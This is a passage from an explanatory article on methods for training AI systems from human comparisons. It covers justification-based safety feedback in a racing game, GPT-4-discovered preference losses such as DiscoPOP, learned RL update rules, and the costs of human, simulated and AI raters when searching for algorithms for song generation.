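Gemini's judgements were also weak. It picked the video that showed more progress on the task in 51.5% of comparisons, picked the wrong one in 15.0%, and expressed no preference in 33.5%. When it chose, it was right about 77% of the time. The reward code may have compensated for some of these errors, but a song system's reward code would be much less reliable.

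### Asking raters for a reason

A person comparing two clips can also give a reason for the choice. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple car-racing game. Its method, DROPJ, first trains a network to imitate the game, using 600 recorded plays. A person then drives in this learned simulator for about five minutes and deliberately makes mistakes, such as leaving the road. The program cuts the recordings into clips and picks pairs at random. The researchers briefly tried other ways of picking pairs and found no significant advantage.

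Raters first say whether each clip is safe. If only one is, the program treats it as strongly preferred and gives it a target probability of 1. If both are safe, the rater picks the better one, which gets a target of 0.75. The reward model trains on these targets with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two clips' rewards is

$$\log\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \log 3 \approx 1.1.$$

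When the target is 1, the loss always falls as the gap between the rewards widens, so comparisons decided by safety push the rewards further apart than comparisons decided by speed.

The questions about safety took raters little extra time, an average of 7.9 seconds per pair compared with 7.1 seconds for an ordinary comparison. After 500 answers, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than after training on ordinary comparisons. It also slowed down on turns and earned significantly less game reward than the version trained on comparisons that allowed ties.

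These results come from ten test drives per method and mainly one person's answers. The method also treats two unsafe clips as equal, even if one car briefly touches the grass and the other never returns to the road. It still worked with many wrong answers about which of two safe clips was better, but failed when more than about 15% of the answers involving danger were wrong.

Driving in a learned simulator could partly solve the problem of rare events, because a person can steer into danger on purpose. But the simulator learns from recordings, so it can't be relied on to simulate a flooded road or a flock of birds that never appeared in them.

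Reasons may be even more useful for songs. After listeners have spent six minutes on two songs, saying why they prefer one takes only another second. Their choice provides at most 1 bit of information, and picking one of four equally likely reasons could add 2 more, so the same listening time could yield up to three times as much information. None of the song experiments described earlier tested this, and listeners may not know why they prefer a song.

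### What researchers have tested on large tasks

Reward-gradient methods, such as the ReFL stage of WanSong's training, are another alternative to ordinary reinforcement learning. They compute gradients from the learned reward back to the generator's parameters. This is possible for a song generator but much harder for driving, where the calculation has to include other drivers' reactions.

| Method | How judgements shape the policy | Largest or most realistic test | Source of the judgements |
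|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with reinforcement learning | The policy tries many outputs and repeats those with a high learned reward | 20-second music clips | Members of the public |
| DPO | Training makes preferred outputs more likely | Songs of up to five and a half minutes | Music experts |
| Reward gradients (with DPO) | Training follows the slope of a learned reward | Songs of up to five minutes | People |
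| ICPL | A language model revises reward code after each choice | Simulated robots, including a humanoid | A program, then volunteers |
| CoRe | Comparisons select reward code and train a second reward | Robot-arm tasks, some on a real arm | A vision-language model |
| DROPJ | Comparisons decided by safety have more influence | A simple car-racing game | People |

The table doesn't rank the methods, because nobody ran them on the same task with the same raters. In it, the methods tested on whole songs use simple comparisons or rankings, while those that use richer feedback or written rewards have been tested only on short physical tasks. Testing richer feedback or written rewards on whole songs would be a reasonable next step.

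### A language model that invents loss functions

Researchers designed all of these methods by hand. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) kept the structure of DPO but let GPT-4 replace its loss function. DPO uses the loss $\log(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is zero at the start of training and rises as the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the other one. Another method, SLiC, uses $\max(0,\,1-x)$, which is zero once $x$ reaches 1, so that pair of outputs no longer changes the model.

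GPT-4 received several known losses with their scores and wrote a new one as code. After checking that the code ran, a program used the loss to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 7,000 comparisons. The trained model then answered the questions in MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10. GPT-4 received the score and proposed another loss. The researchers tested about 100 losses this way, then tried the best ones on other tasks.

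| Loss | MT-Bench score, used in the search | Wins against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval | Wins against human-preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% | 88.3% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% | 84.7% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% | 88.5% |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | 13.2% | 87.6% |

DBAQL had the highest score in the search but did slightly worse than DPO on both new tasks. It may have come first by luck. A publicly released model trained with the standard DPO recipe scored 7.810 on MT-Bench and the researchers' own DPO model scored 7.888, a gap nearly as large as DBAQL's lead over DPO. Even if 100 losses were equally good, the highest score would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by chance.

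Lu and colleagues chose LRML as their main discovery because it did well across several tasks, and named it DiscoPOP. It scored two percentage points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, where each figure has a standard error of about one point, and no higher on summaries. GPT-4 judged both tests, so the table contains no new human judgements. The search found promising variants of DPO, but none that could clearly replace it.

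DiscoPOP also has an odd flaw. Its loss blends DPO's with an exponential:

$$f(x) = (1-w)\log(1+e^{-x}) + w\,e^{-x}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/0.05}}.$$

At the start of training, $x$ is 0 and the loss is 0.847. If the preferred output becomes slightly more likely and $x$ rises to 0.1, the loss rises to 0.874 when it should fall. If $x$ moves the wrong way, to −0.1, the loss falls to 0.787. Near the starting point, a small step towards the output that the rater rejected therefore reduces the loss.

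Lu and colleagues suggest that this dip in the loss might help by adding some randomness to training, but it can also do harm. In a separate test, they trained a model to write positive film reviews, and with $\beta$ set to 0.01 it got stuck writing mostly negative ones. They suspect that training had settled in the dip. The search had kept $\beta$ at 0.05, so it could not have revealed the problem.

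### Learning the update rule itself

An automated search can change more than the loss. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in Nature in 2025, Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a network to learn the rule for updating a policy from experience. Many policies trained in a large collection of environments, and the search adjusted the rule to increase the rewards they earned. The learned rule outperformed existing ones on the Atari benchmark and also did well on benchmarks that were not used in the search.

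The result shows that a search can improve on rules designed by experts when every attempt has a score. Automated researchers, systems in which language models plan and run whole experiments, can test ideas faster than people can. But they also need a way to measure whether an experiment improved anything, and there is no such measure for a songwriting system.

### The cost of a search without a score

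Suppose a developer wants to test 100 variants of an algorithm that learns from people's comparisons. Each variant needs about three training runs to reduce the effect of luck, and each run uses 2,000 comparisons. The total is

$$100 \times 3 \times 2{,}000 = 600{,}000 \text{ comparisons}.$$

At 4 seconds per comparison, about the pace of the 2017 raters, this would take one person about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. Comparing pairs of three-minute songs would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work, and cost about $430,000 at the US minimum wage. The developer would still have to find out which of the 300 trained policies wrote the best songs.

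A search like DiscoPOP's avoids much of this listening time because every candidate trains on the same comparisons. Collecting 2,000 comparisons of whole songs would take 200 hours, but it would only have to be done once. Reusing comparisons works for testing a new loss function, but not for variants that change which pairs listeners hear or what answers they can give, because each of those variants needs different data.

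Judging the results would still take a long time. Showing that listeners prefer one system's songs 52.5% of the time takes about 1,600 comparisons, and doing this for 100 variants would take 16,000 hours. A quick first round, with 100 comparisons per variant, would take only 1,000 hours. But its standard error would be five percentage points, twice the improvement the developer hopes to detect, so the developer would probably discard many of the best variants.

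### Simulated raters

Most researchers avoid these costs with a simulated rater, often called a scripted teacher. This is a program that answers according to the task's true reward, like the control in the 2017 experiments. Christiano and colleagues also used one to test changes to their system.

Simulated raters answer instantly and make experiments easy to repeat, but they can mislead researchers about what works with people. On most games in the 2017 Atari experiments, training on human answers often worked only as well as training on 40% fewer simulated answers. On Ant and Enduro, human answers worked better because people rewarded useful progress that simulated raters did not. A search that used only simulated answers could therefore discard a method that makes good use of human judgement.

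Simulated raters also can't test every kind of feedback. The racing game has a true reward, but Kazantzidis and colleagues could not apply it to clips from their learned simulator, so they needed real people. A more elaborate program could make deliberate mistakes or give reasons, but its designer would have to know in advance how people make mistakes and which reasons they give. For songs, the designer would first have to write the reward that the comparisons were supposed to reveal.

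### Searching on one task and using the result on another

A developer could instead search on a task with a reliable score and hope that the result works on other tasks. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a search for a preference loss on simulated robots in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in 2017. Each candidate loss gets an objective score, so the search needs no human judgements. The resulting loss is then used to train language models.

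A search on robot tasks could find an algorithm that handles problems many tasks share, such as careless answers. But DiscoPOP's improvement over DPO on conversation didn't carry over to summaries, although both tasks involve text. Songs and robot movement have much less in common. The usual robot rewards can be added up moment by moment, so a search on robots wouldn't favor an algorithm that can learn to value a returning theme.

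A better test task would share the difficulties of the real one. For example, a developer could simulate listeners who like a melody to return, have different tastes and sometimes lose concentration. Since the developer would know each simulated listener's preferences, they could measure how well an algorithm learned them. This wouldn't show which songs people like, but it could rule out algorithms that can't learn such preferences at all.

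### AI judges as the score

An AI judge can score any work without a known reward, but its mistakes affect the search. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to compare text descriptions of a simulated robot arm's attempts. Its choices matched a scripted teacher's only 58.2% of the time. Early in training, both attempts often fail, and it is hard to say which failure is better.

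Tu and colleagues then asked about each pair in both orders and kept only consistent answers, which raised agreement to 64.8%. They also had the language model invent better attempts, to give the reward model clearer contrasts to learn from. As the policy improved, agreement rose to 72.3%. These figures measure agreement with a hand-written reward, so they don't show whether people would agree with the judge.

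Weak judges can still be useful for ranking whole systems, as TuneJury was for song generators. But TuneJury was barely better than chance on songs from some new generators, which is a problem because the search is meant to find algorithms that produce something new. A search also optimises against its judge, so if the judge overrates polished production, the search will favour algorithms that yield polished songs, even if no single training run exploits the judge directly.

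A practical compromise would be to train with one AI judge, rank the variants with another, and ask people to compare only the finalists. With five finalists and 1,600 comparisons of whole songs for each, listeners would need 800 hours instead of 16,000. People would still hear only the variants that the second judge ranked highest, so the search could miss an algorithm whose songs they would have preferred.
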